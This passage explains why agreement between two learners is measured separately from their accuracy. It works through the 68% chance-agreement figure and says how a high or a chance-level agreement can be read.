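Agreement between learners has to be measured separately from accuracy, because people can agree and still be wrong. Two learners who each match the feature on 80% of yes-or-no cases would agree with each other on 68% if their mistakes were unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 95%, they are making mostly the same mistakes and have probably learned the same concept, though not quite the machine's. If they agree on about 68%, each may have learned a different version of the concept, or both may be unsure and answering inconsistently.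 Asking them again a few weeks later would help distinguish these two possibilities, as it does for bookends.
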